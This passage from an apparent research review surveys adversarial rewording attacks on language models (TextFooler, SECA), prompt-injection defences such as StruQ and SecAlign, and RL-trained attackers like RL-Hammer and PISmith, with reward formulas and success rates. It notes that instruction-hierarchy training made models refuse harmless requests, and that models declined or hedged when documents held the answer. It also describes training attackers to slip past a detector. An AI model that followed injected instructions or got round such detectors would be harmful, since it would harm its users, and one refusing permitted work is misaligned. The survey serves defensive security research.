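Early attacks of this kind targeted classifiers, often ones built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. It first deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the right label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and keeps those that are the same part of speech and don't push the sentence's similarity to the original below a threshold. On five sets of reviews and news articles, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from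 86–98% to 7–19%.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacement words from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. These words fit the sentence but can change its meaning, since "bad" fits most sentences that "good" does.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked whether such attacks met their own constraints. They tested TextFooler and the genetic search from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), but not BERT-Attack. People rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic search 2.70. In one film review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" had become a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts.

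Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that its changes preserved the meaning. They also made it reject swaps that introduced grammatical errors. Its success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, for example from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews. When they ran both search methods under the same rules, the genetic search did slightly better, so TextFooler's higher published success rate had come from looser rules.

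Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, did include BERT-Attack. They paid people to judge individual word swaps, then estimated how often all the swaps in a successful attack were acceptable. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps passed when people saw them in context, so three swaps would all pass only about 1.4% of the time. Across four attack methods, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. They treated swaps as independent and counted an attack as invalid if it had even one bad swap, but a much more lenient standard would still leave few valid examples. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most attacks it examined often produced unnatural text and did not properly preserve the right label.

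### How SECA searches

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, brought the stricter standard to chat models. SECA stands for Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks. The target model, $T$, answers a multiple-choice question and explains its choice. The attacker picks a wrong option, $y^*$, usually the one the model already finds most plausible, and rewords the original question $x_0$ to solve

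$$\max_x \; \log P_T(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{SE}(x, x_0) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; x \in \mathcal{X}_P.$$

$\text{SE}$ is 1 if a checking model classifies the two questions as equivalent and 0 otherwise. $\mathcal{X}_P$ is the set of texts that a proposing model generates. Liang and colleagues treat these texts as coherent because language models normally produce coherent prose, and they measure perplexity afterwards to confirm this. The attack targets only the letter of the wrong option, since a model that starts its answer with a wrong letter tends to generate a made-up justification for it.

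The checker applies five tests. The original question and the new one must imply each other. The new question must also add nothing beyond the original and its answer options, omit nothing essential, keep the same meaning and have the same right answer. Suppose the original question is "How many legs do three spiders have in total?" and the options are 18, 24, 30 and 32.

| Edited question | Equivalent? | Coherent? | Reason |
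|---|---|---|---|
| What is the combined number of legs on three spiders? | Yes | Yes | Only the wording changes |
| How many legs do three insects have in total? | No | Yes | The right answer changes from 24 to 18 |
| How many legs do spiders have? | No | Yes | The number of spiders is missing |
| How many legs do three Brazilian spiders have in total? | No | Yes | It adds a detail, although the answer is still 24 |
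| Answer wrongly: how many legs do three spiders have in total? | No | Yes | It asks for a false answer |
| How mny legz do thre spidrs hve in totl? | Yes | No | People can read it, but it is not normal writing |

The search starts with three copies of the original question. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, writes three rewordings of each, following randomly varied instructions to avoid repeats. The attacker measures how likely each rewording makes the wrong answer. Only those that beat the best question so far go to the checker, the larger GPT-4.1-Mini, which compares them with the original question. The three strongest questions that have passed start the next round.

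The attack runs for at most 30 rounds and tries up to 270 rewordings. It needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients, so it also works on closed models that report probabilities.

### What the rewordings did

Liang and colleagues used 347 questions in 16 subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They kept only questions for which all seven target models assigned the highest probability to the right answer. An attack succeeded if, at least once in 30 attempts, the model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 judged false or unfaithful to the question. The table shows the share of questions on which attacks succeeded in a comparison with GCG that used a subset of 218 questions.

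| Target model | Unchanged question | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

The two Llama models gave a false answer at least once to about half of the unchanged questions, so many failures needed no rewording. The effect of rewording is clearer on GPT-4o-Mini. Its failure rate over 30 attempts was at most 6% in any subject with unchanged questions, but with SECA's questions it ranged from 7% in international law to 46% in mathematics, physics and clinical knowledge. On a single attempt, SECA's success rate was between 3% and 34%.

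GCG is a weak baseline. Its initial nonsense suffix made the wrong answer less likely, and its fairly small search could not reverse this. Nearly all its prompts also failed the equivalence check. A comparison with random rewordings from SECA's proposing model would have been more useful, because it would show how often an ordinary change of wording causes a false answer. SECA looks for the worst of up to 270 versions, so its success rate greatly overstates the risk to a user who writes only one.

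Liang and colleagues found that the successful questions were usually longer than the originals and used more varied vocabulary. They suggest that both changes make the point of a question harder to pick out.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) applied SECA to models that answer from documents supplied with the question. For closed models, it replaced the token probabilities with a second model's score for how badly each answer departed from the documents. Among questions that GPT-5-mini had first answered faithfully, the attack succeeded on 70% in one dataset and about 25% in two others. The dataset with the 70% rate contains deliberately false documents, so a model fails if it answers from true general knowledge instead. The lower figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

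### Rewriting by agents and by reinforcement learning

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that look for evidence about a political claim and then label it true or false. The attacker sees only the label, which is much less information than SECA needs. One agent, running on GPT-4o, rewrites the claim. If the attempt fails, a second agent reads all the earlier attempts and revises the first agent's instructions. The attacker gets up to ten attempts per claim. Each rewrite must meet two similarity thresholds and pass two checks by language models, one for meaning and one for coherence.

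Within ten tries, the attack fooled three modern fact-checkers on 20% to 40% of claims. Without the second agent, it fooled them on 15% to 36%, so most of the success came from the rewriting. TextFooler and three similar attacks succeeded on at most 4%, but they need probabilities and so had to be developed on a substitute model. An older system, ClaimBuster, failed on 97% of claims. It relies on keyword matching and often replied that it lacked enough information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as an error.

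Successful rewrites often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", so they may not have kept the original meaning. For example, "The mayor reportedly raised taxes" can be true even if the mayor did not raise taxes, so a fact-checker that labels it differently from "The mayor raised taxes" may be right both times.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, combined token substitution with reinforcement learning. Like TextFooler, their attack finds the most influential tokens by deleting each in turn. A version of BERT then proposes replacements, after policy-gradient training with the reward

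$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{sem}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{adv}}$ is the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label, and $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the similarity between the original and altered texts. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 1, so similarity had no weight and the reward did not discourage changes in meaning. The paper's examples are misspellings rather than synonyms. RL-ATTACK combines the two families of attack, but in this form it searches for small edits without enforcing semantic equivalence.

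Chen and colleagues first attacked BERT classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The attack cut their accuracy to 2% or less with about 15 queries per example. An untrained version of the attack cut it to between 2% and 6%, so training added little in absolute terms.

For jailbreaks, they trained the attacker against Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, and tried its prompts on chat models. On GPT-5.4-mini, training raised the share of successful requests from 2.3% to 7.4% when Llama Guard judged the replies, but only from 15.6% to 16.0% when OpenAI's moderation service did. The moderation service is the fairer judge because the attacker had not trained against it. With that judge, training raised success on the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo from 38.5% to 58.0%.

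### When the judge of meaning is wrong

A high similarity score does not guarantee that a reworded question keeps its meaning. Sharma and colleagues adapted GCG to replace words inside a question, allowing only swaps that kept the similarity score above a threshold. On two models with a billion parameters each, 80% to 100% of these attacks appeared to succeed. A language model then checked whether the original and altered questions implied each other, and the success rate fell to between 0% and 20%. With a threshold of 0.95 out of 1, 7% of attacks on one model and none on the other survived the check. The samples were small, but the drop was large at every threshold.

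Language models are better judges of meaning, but they also make mistakes. One attack that Sharma and colleagues present as successful changed a question about the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake to one about the "leading theory". The document says experts first suspected one fault and later blamed another, so the two questions arguably have different answers. Liang and colleagues show a question about the "wild progenitor" of maize gradually turning into one about a "historical plant", though maize's wild ancestor, teosinte, still grows in Mexico.

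Both teams compared their checker with two human raters. Cohen's kappa measures such agreement as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. SECA's checker scored 0.74 with one rater and 0.63 with the other, and Sharma and colleagues' checker scored 0.68 and 0.64. People do not always agree with each other either. Three raters in Bethany and colleagues' study reached a similar kappa of 0.61 on equivalence. They rated a separate set of claims, which Bethany and colleagues used to choose the similarity thresholds, and nobody rated the attacks themselves.

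The errors made by SECA's checker all favoured the attacker, which kappa does not show. The checker never rejected a rewording that the raters accepted, but the raters rejected 23% and 32% of those it had passed. Liang and colleagues report no equivalence errors in SECA's final questions, but they measured this with the same checker they used in the search.

As a rough correction, suppose 23% to 32% of SECA's successes were invalid. The success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B would fall from 37% to between 25% and 29%, still well above the 10% for unchanged questions. On Llama 3 8B, it would fall from 81% to between 55% and 63%, no higher than the rate for unchanged questions.

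The true share of invalid successes could be higher, because a search for wrong answers also tends to find the checker's mistakes. Suppose a proposer writes 900 equivalent rewordings and 100 that change the meaning, and the checker passes all of the first group and 30 of the second. About 3% of the rewordings that pass are invalid. But if equivalent rewordings cause a wrong answer 1% of the time and invalid ones 50% of the time, the search will find 9 valid successes and 15 invalid ones. Human raters need to check the successful attacks, not just a random sample of rewordings.

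### Defences against rewording

Training on reworded examples has had mixed results. Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's altered reviews to BERT's training data and found no significant gain in robustness. Hauser and colleagues had more success by swapping in random similar words throughout training, which is fast enough to give the model new variants in every batch. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on news articles and from 90% to 30% on restaurant and shop reviews. Against a version of BERT-Attack with stricter limits on word choice, the same training cut success on news articles only from 21% to 19%.

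Hauser and colleagues then added a vote, much like SmoothLLM's, over eight copies of each text in which some words were replaced by similar ones. This cut every attack's success rate to below 5% and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the attacks seem to have targeted the classifier without the vote, so the result may not hold against an attacker who plans for the vote.

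A chat service could similarly reword a user's question several times and compare the answers. This might work well against SECA on GPT-4o-Mini, which gave false answers to at most 2% of unchanged questions on a single attempt. If most rewordings gave the same results as the unchanged question, the correct answer would usually be the most common. But the service would need a reliable way to paraphrase questions and to tell whether two long answers agree, so it would again face the problem of judging meaning. An attacker could also search for a question whose paraphrases produce false answers. Liang and colleagues did not test any defence, and Sharma and colleagues left defences to future work.

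Bethany and colleagues tested a defence in 2026. They had GPT-4o simplify each claim before the fact-checker read it, which cut the attack's success rate on three modern systems from 30% to 11%, from 40% to 21% and from 20% to 10%. The simplifier's instructions included removing ambiguous qualifiers, so some of the benefit may come from turning a hedged claim back into the original one. A user who meant the hedge would then get a verdict on the wrong claim. They also seem to have tested the defence only on rewrites that weren't designed to get past it.

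Consistency training, which Shah and colleagues used against jailbreaks and prompt injections, could also teach a model to treat two wordings of a factual question alike. Their results do not show whether this would reduce false answers, and the model could learn to give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. This is safer than a confident mistake, but it gives an attacker another way to make the model useless. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, 56% of the failures caused by the version of SECA that used token probabilities involved declining or hedging. That version was designed to push models towards saying they could not answer. The version without probabilities was not, but models still declined or hedged in 23% of its successful attacks, even though the documents contained the answer.

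## RL-Hammer and other attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker policy is a language model that learns to write attacks by trial and error. Researchers have built several since 2025, mostly to test prompt-injection defences that train a model to obey an instruction only if it comes from a source with the authority to give it.

### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the sources of text that OpenAI's models read. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools such as web searches. The model should ignore a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

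Wallace and colleagues trained the model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split up requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They counted every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, so the model also learned to ignore any legitimate instructions there.

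On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini, although Wallace and colleagues had warned that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels.

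*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old payphone trick. Payphones sent control signals down the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller who played the right tone could call for free. Phone companies fixed this by sending the two on separate channels. StruQ likewise takes the developer's prompt and the untrusted data as separate inputs. A program marks the boundary between them with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot fake a boundary.

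The model then has to learn what the boundary means. Chen, Piet and colleagues pasted an extra instruction into the data of up to half of the training examples and kept the response to the real prompt as the correct answer. If $x$ is the input and $y_w$ the correct response, the training minimises

$$L_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x).$$

On Llama 7B, no hand-written attack then succeeded more than 1% of the time, but GCG still succeeded on 58% of test inputs, down from 97%.

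Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed the training objective for this weakness. StruQ makes the correct response more likely but does nothing directly about $y_l$, the response to the injected instruction. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one lowers the other. A language model can write so many different texts that raising the probability of one may barely affect another. SecAlign therefore trains on both responses, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation. If $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of a response $y$ since training began, the training minimises

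$$L_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the changes count. At the start, both changes are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the correct response by 5 and lowers that of the wrong one by 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value SecAlign uses, the loss falls to about 0.08.

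The strongest of three optimised attacks succeeded on 97% of inputs to an undefended Llama 3 8B, 45% when the model was trained with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. Neither defence trains on optimised attacks, partly because GCG takes over 30 minutes per example. Both instead train on examples with an instruction inserted in one of a few fixed ways, which replaces the inner maximisation in the min-max problem.

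Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign made larger models much worse at ordinary agent tasks. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the models learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, even if it was the user's. They moved about half of the injections to the beginning. This raised the share of tasks that a defended Llama 3.3 70B completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for agents, from 15.5% to 84.5%. They also used the model's own answers as training labels instead of an older model's. Fixed attacks then succeeded in 1.9% of AgentDojo tests. Three later attackers, RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith, targeted this model or its 8-billion-parameter version, and Nasr and colleagues retested StruQ and Meta-SecAlign among other defences.

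### The first trained attackers

Trained attackers are older than these defences. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that made a DeepMind chatbot reply offensively. "Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. The researchers had a language model write 500,000 questions, sent them to the chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%.

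They then trained the question-writer with reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward. To keep the questions varied, they added a penalty for moving too far from the question-writer's original way of writing. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the question-writer kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied but produced fewer offensive replies. At one setting, the questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid human testers had written.

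This method needs a classifier for each kind of failure, which is a problem for prompt injection, where the attacker might want almost anything. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, solved this at OpenAI by having a language model write the goals, each with its own criterion, for example that the reply urges the user to exercise. A second model reads the target's reply, and the probability it gives to "yes, this meets the criterion" becomes the reward. The attacker makes several attempts in a row and gets a higher reward if each new attack differs in style from the earlier ones. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also starts from goals in plain language and reports better attacks even on kinds of goal absent from training.

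Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker by rewarding it for confusing the undefended model, then used its injections as training data for their defence. GPT-Red, a later system, trains an attacker and its defenders together.

### How an attacker learns, and when it cannot

Suppose the attacker wants an agent to unlock the user's front door. The policy writes eight versions of the injected text. A program puts each one into a tool's output, runs the agent, and checks whether it called the unlocking tool with the right details. The reward $r_i$ for version $i$ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise.

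Most recent attackers turn these rewards into an update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from work on mathematical reasoning. It compares each attack with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. $A_i$ is called the advantage. If one attack in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1, so a success counts for more when it is rare.

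The trainer then adjusts the policy's weights to maximise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$K$ is the number of attacks in the group, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of attack $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Raising $\rho_i$ for a successful attack increases the total only until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\epsilon$, which stops one lucky attack from changing the policy too much at once. The last term is a penalty like the one Perez and colleagues used, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG also compares sampled results with an average, but uses the comparison to choose tokens in one suffix, whereas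 GRPO changes the model that generates the attacks.

If all eight attacks in a group fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the policy can't learn which attack came closest. Good defences make this sparse-reward problem severe. If each attack has a 30% chance of success, about 94% of groups contain at least one success. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 1% do, and the policy learns nothing from nearly all its queries.

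Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained an attacker with plain GRPO. It succeeded about 60% of the time against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, but its success rate stayed near zero against models with defences, even after long training.

### Learning on a weak and a strong target together

RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues released in October 2025, gets its early successes from attacking a weaker model. Training on the weak model first and moving to the strong one later did not work, because the policy had specialised by then. An attacker trained only on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 100% of test goals against that model and on none against GPT-4o. Partway through such training, however, the policy occasionally wrote an attack that also worked on a strong model.

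RL-Hammer therefore sends every attack to both targets from the start. The reward is the share of targets on which the attack succeeds. Suppose that, in a group of eight attacks, one works on both models, three work only on the weak one and four fail. The advantages for these three outcomes are about 1.98, 0.54 and −0.90, respectively. The policy can learn from the weak model while successes on the strong one are still rare, and an attack that works on both gets a much higher advantage as soon as it appears.

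Wen and colleagues also dropped the penalty for moving away from the original model, since an attacker does not need to stay good at anything else. Even a small penalty had noticeably weakened the attacks. To stop the policy from rambling, they rewarded an attack only if it was enclosed in a set format.

The attacker was a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Wen and colleagues trained it on 310 goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent has one tool for the user's task and another that the attacker wants it to call. The table shows success on 100 other goals. Each RL-Hammer figure is for an attacker trained against the model in that row, except that the attacker used on Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained against the 8B version.

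| Target | Best other attack tested | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 21% | 98% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |

GCG was the best other attack on both Meta-SecAlign models, but Wen and colleagues did not report GCG results for the last four models in the table. These results show that the near-zero rates from fixed attacks were weak evidence of how well the models would withstand a trained attacker.

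InjecAgent is close to a worst case for the defender, because the agent has only two tools. On AgentDojo, which gives the agent many more, RL-Hammer succeeded on 51% of tests against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the failures came from the agents' limited skill. When Wen and colleagues gave the attacker's instructions to the agents as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%.

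Attacks transferred unevenly between models. The attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded on 70% of goals against Meta-SecAlign-70B and 56% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on 1% against GPT-5 and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5. Someone attacking a particular closed model may therefore have to train on that model, which takes many queries. With 310 goals, eight attacks per goal and 40 passes through the data, RL-Hammer sends each target about 99,000 attacks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might notice and ban the account.

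The trained policy often puts nearly the same sentences before and after every goal, so an attacker could reuse those sentences without running the policy. Rewards for variety did little to change this. When the reward measured differences in wording, the policy varied its capital letters and phrasing, and when it measured differences in meaning, the policy opened with irrelevant questions. This repetition of one strategy, called mode collapse, matters a great deal to defenders who want to train on the attacks.

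A perplexity filter caught none of RL-Hammer's attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 85% of GCG's. GPT-4o-mini, used as a detector, initially caught 85% of RL-Hammer's attacks. After Wen and colleagues added a reward for evading GPT-4o-mini, it caught none, and the attacks still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Comparing one failure with another

AutoInject, released in February 2026, tries to learn something even when every attack fails. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, keep a record of the best suffix so far, $x^*$. For each new suffix $x$, they ask GPT-4o-mini which of the two is more likely to work. The probability it gives to the new one becomes part of the reward:

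$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{success}} + \beta\, r_{\text{utility}} + \gamma\, P(x \text{ is better than } x^*).$$

The second term rewards attacks that also let the agent finish the user's task, so the user is less likely to notice. It is optional because a real attacker often cannot tell whether the user got what they wanted. The third term can give different rewards to eight failed attacks.

This comparison is only GPT-4o-mini's prediction of what would work on another model. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of failures, small random differences between the predictions can produce advantages as large as those from real successes. In the researchers' own tests, the comparisons still seemed to help against hard targets. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded in 36.6% of tests against GPT-5-nano. Its success rate was 25.0% without the comparisons, 19.4% with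 the comparisons but without policy updates, and 17.4% without either. Against GPT-4.1-nano, the full method succeeded in 97.7% of tests and the version without comparisons or policy updates in 90.5%, so most of the success on that easier target came from making many attempts.

AutoInject also differs from RL-Hammer in that it trains afresh for each combination of user task and attacker's goal, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and up to 260 queries. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, it succeeded on 58.0% of combinations against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% against GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano. The best fixed template for each model reached 23.6%, 20.5% and 1.6%, respectively. These gaps are partly due to AutoInject's many queries, which give it chances to improve that a fixed template doesn't get.

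It is fairer to compare AutoInject with other searches on a similar budget. An evolutionary search like the one Nasr and colleagues used did about as well on two small open models, with 40.0% against AutoInject's 42.5% on Qwen3-4B and 35.0% for both on Gemma3-4B. On the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, it reached only 13.9%, compared with AutoInject's 36.6%. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr wrote their own version of that search because the original code was not public, so their implementation could account for some of the difference.

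Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, AutoInject succeeded on 21.9% of a set of especially hard AgentDojo tasks, while the best template attack succeeded on 3.1%. These percentages are consistent with 7 and 1 successes out of 32, so the true rates are quite uncertain. They also can't be compared with RL-Hammer's 99% against the same model, which was measured on InjecAgent, a much easier benchmark.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr compared AutoInject and RL-Hammer directly by training both on GPT-5-nano and testing the resulting attacks on other models. With one fixed goal across 16 banking tasks, AutoInject's suffixes succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and RL-Hammer's attacks 22.9%. On the three other models, neither exceeded 8%. When the attacks had to work on different kinds of task, AutoInject did significantly better on most models. RL-Hammer had a budget of 3,900 queries in this test. If that was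 the total, it was about 4% of the queries used in Wen and colleagues' training run, and the comparison probably understates what RL-Hammer can do.

### Keeping the search varied and using rare successes

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PISmith* that sparse rewards cause a second problem. When an attack succeeds, GRPO reinforces its exact phrasing, and the policy soon writes near-copies of it. If those copies fail on other tasks, the policy no longer produces anything different enough to succeed. As the attacks become less varied, entropy falls, meaning the policy is less uncertain about its next token.

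PISmith, released in March 2026, adds an entropy bonus only when entropy falls below a set level, and makes the bonus larger when the average reward is low. A constant bonus could reward the policy for writing random words early in training, when there are hardly any other rewards.

The second change gives rare successes more weight. In ordinary GRPO, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so with one success in eight, the seven failures together count as much as the success. Yin and colleagues point out that a failure only rules out one phrasing, while a success shows a way through the defence. When the average reward $\bar r$ is below a threshold $\tau$, they multiply the advantage of each success by

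$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau}.$$

With a maximum of 5 and a threshold of 0.5, if one attempt in eight succeeded, the multiplier would be 4, raising that attempt's advantage from 2.65 to about 10.6. The multiplier falls to 1 as successes become common.

Yin and colleagues used just 100 question-answering examples to train an attacker based on Qwen3-4B, then tested it on 13 benchmarks that also included searches and long documents. The table gives average success rates against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

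| Attack | One attempt | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed template | 7% | not reported |
| PAIR | 16% | not reported |
| Plain GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% | not reported |
| PISmith without extra weight for successes | 57% | not reported |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

The entropy bonus made the larger difference, which fits the idea that the policy must find some successes before it can make better use of them. In this comparison, RL-Hammer and PISmith used the same base model and training examples. RL-Hammer did worst on a set of long documents where the user asks for only the answer, succeeding on 1% of single attempts, compared with 61% for PISmith. Training on 300 examples from three benchmarks instead of 100 from one raised PISmith's average from 87% to 99%.

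On InjecAgent, the two systems were much closer. RL-Hammer succeeded on 86% to 98% of single attempts against four models, and PISmith on 95% to 100%. AgentDojo was harder for PISmith, which succeeded on 62% of single attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano. After more varied training, its success rate against GPT-5-nano rose to 52%. The attacker had trained on AgentDojo's office tasks, and the test covered the whole benchmark, so the test may have overlapped with the training data.

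Yin and colleagues also tried seven other defences, including filters and extra warnings in the prompt. None of them resisted PISmith while keeping the model useful. The defences that blocked more attacks also blocked a lot of harmless text.

### A richer reward for jailbreaks

In jailbreaks, an attacker with access to a model's internals can get a more detailed reward. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It looks at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. In successful attempts, the final answer tended to depend less on the harmful words in the prompt and more on those in the model's own reasoning.

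A simple classifier, trained on these two measurements, separates successes from failures. The reward is the distance from the classifier's dividing line, so one refused prompt can score higher than another. The policy is a very small network that chooses among 17 kinds of revision, such as shortening the prompt or adding an emotional appeal, and a larger model carries out the revision.

With up to five revisions, the attack succeeded on 96% of AdvBench requests to Qwen3-8B. The rate fell to 88% when Lin and colleagues replaced the attention reward with a harmfulness score from GPT-4, and to 82% with a sparse reward of 1 or 0. Choosing revisions at random gave 64%. The sparse reward hindered the attack less here than in the injection experiments, probably because the target was easier to jailbreak. Prompts that worked on Qwen3-8B also succeeded on 64% of requests to OpenAI's o4-mini and 71%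 of those to Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 2% and 3% for GCG.

Lin and colleagues report that their method takes 10.8 seconds per successful attack, compared with 6,480 for GCG and 34 for PAIR. Training the policy took 15 hours. If the per-attack times exclude training, as they appear to, the method's total time falls below GCG's after about nine successful attacks, but below PAIR's only after more than 2,300.

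### What an attacker gains and loses without gradients

Attackers such as RL-Hammer and PISmith need only the target's responses, so they can train directly on a closed model. Their attacks are usually readable, because the policy starts as an ordinary language model and nothing in training favours gibberish. AutoInject is a partial exception, since one of its most successful suffixes repeats an odd word that came from the examples in the attacker's own prompt.

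A standard GCG search runs 256,000 evaluations to find one suffix, more than twice the number of attacks in RL-Hammer's entire training run. Each GCG evaluation takes less compute, because it only scores a fixed opening of the response, while RL-Hammer needs a complete response. But once trained, RL-Hammer can attack a new goal with a single query. AutoInject gives up most of this advantage by training separately for every combination of task and goal. Its limit of 260 queries per combination adds up to nearly 247,000 across AgentDojo's 949 combinations, although it stops early when an attack succeeds.

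The attacker loses the measure of partial progress that GCG gets from the model's probabilities. RL-Hammer and AutoInject make up for this with information from another model, while PISmith tries to learn more from the few successes it finds by giving them extra weight. If a defence made success so rare that the policy never produced one, this weighting would have no effect.

The reward also has to measure accurately whether an attack succeeded. This is mainly a problem for jailbreaks, where the policy will learn to elicit replies that the judge wrongly classifies as harmful. In 2022, Perez and colleagues advised using a classifier with many false positives only to select candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

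Real attackers may not see the reward. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page might learn that it worked if the agent sends them a message, but not if the agent deletes a file. They would have to train on their own copy of a similar agent and hope that the attack transfers. In these experiments, it often did not. A developer testing their own model can see the reward, because they can run the real agent in a test environment and check every action it takes.

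## Twelve published defences retested with stronger attacks

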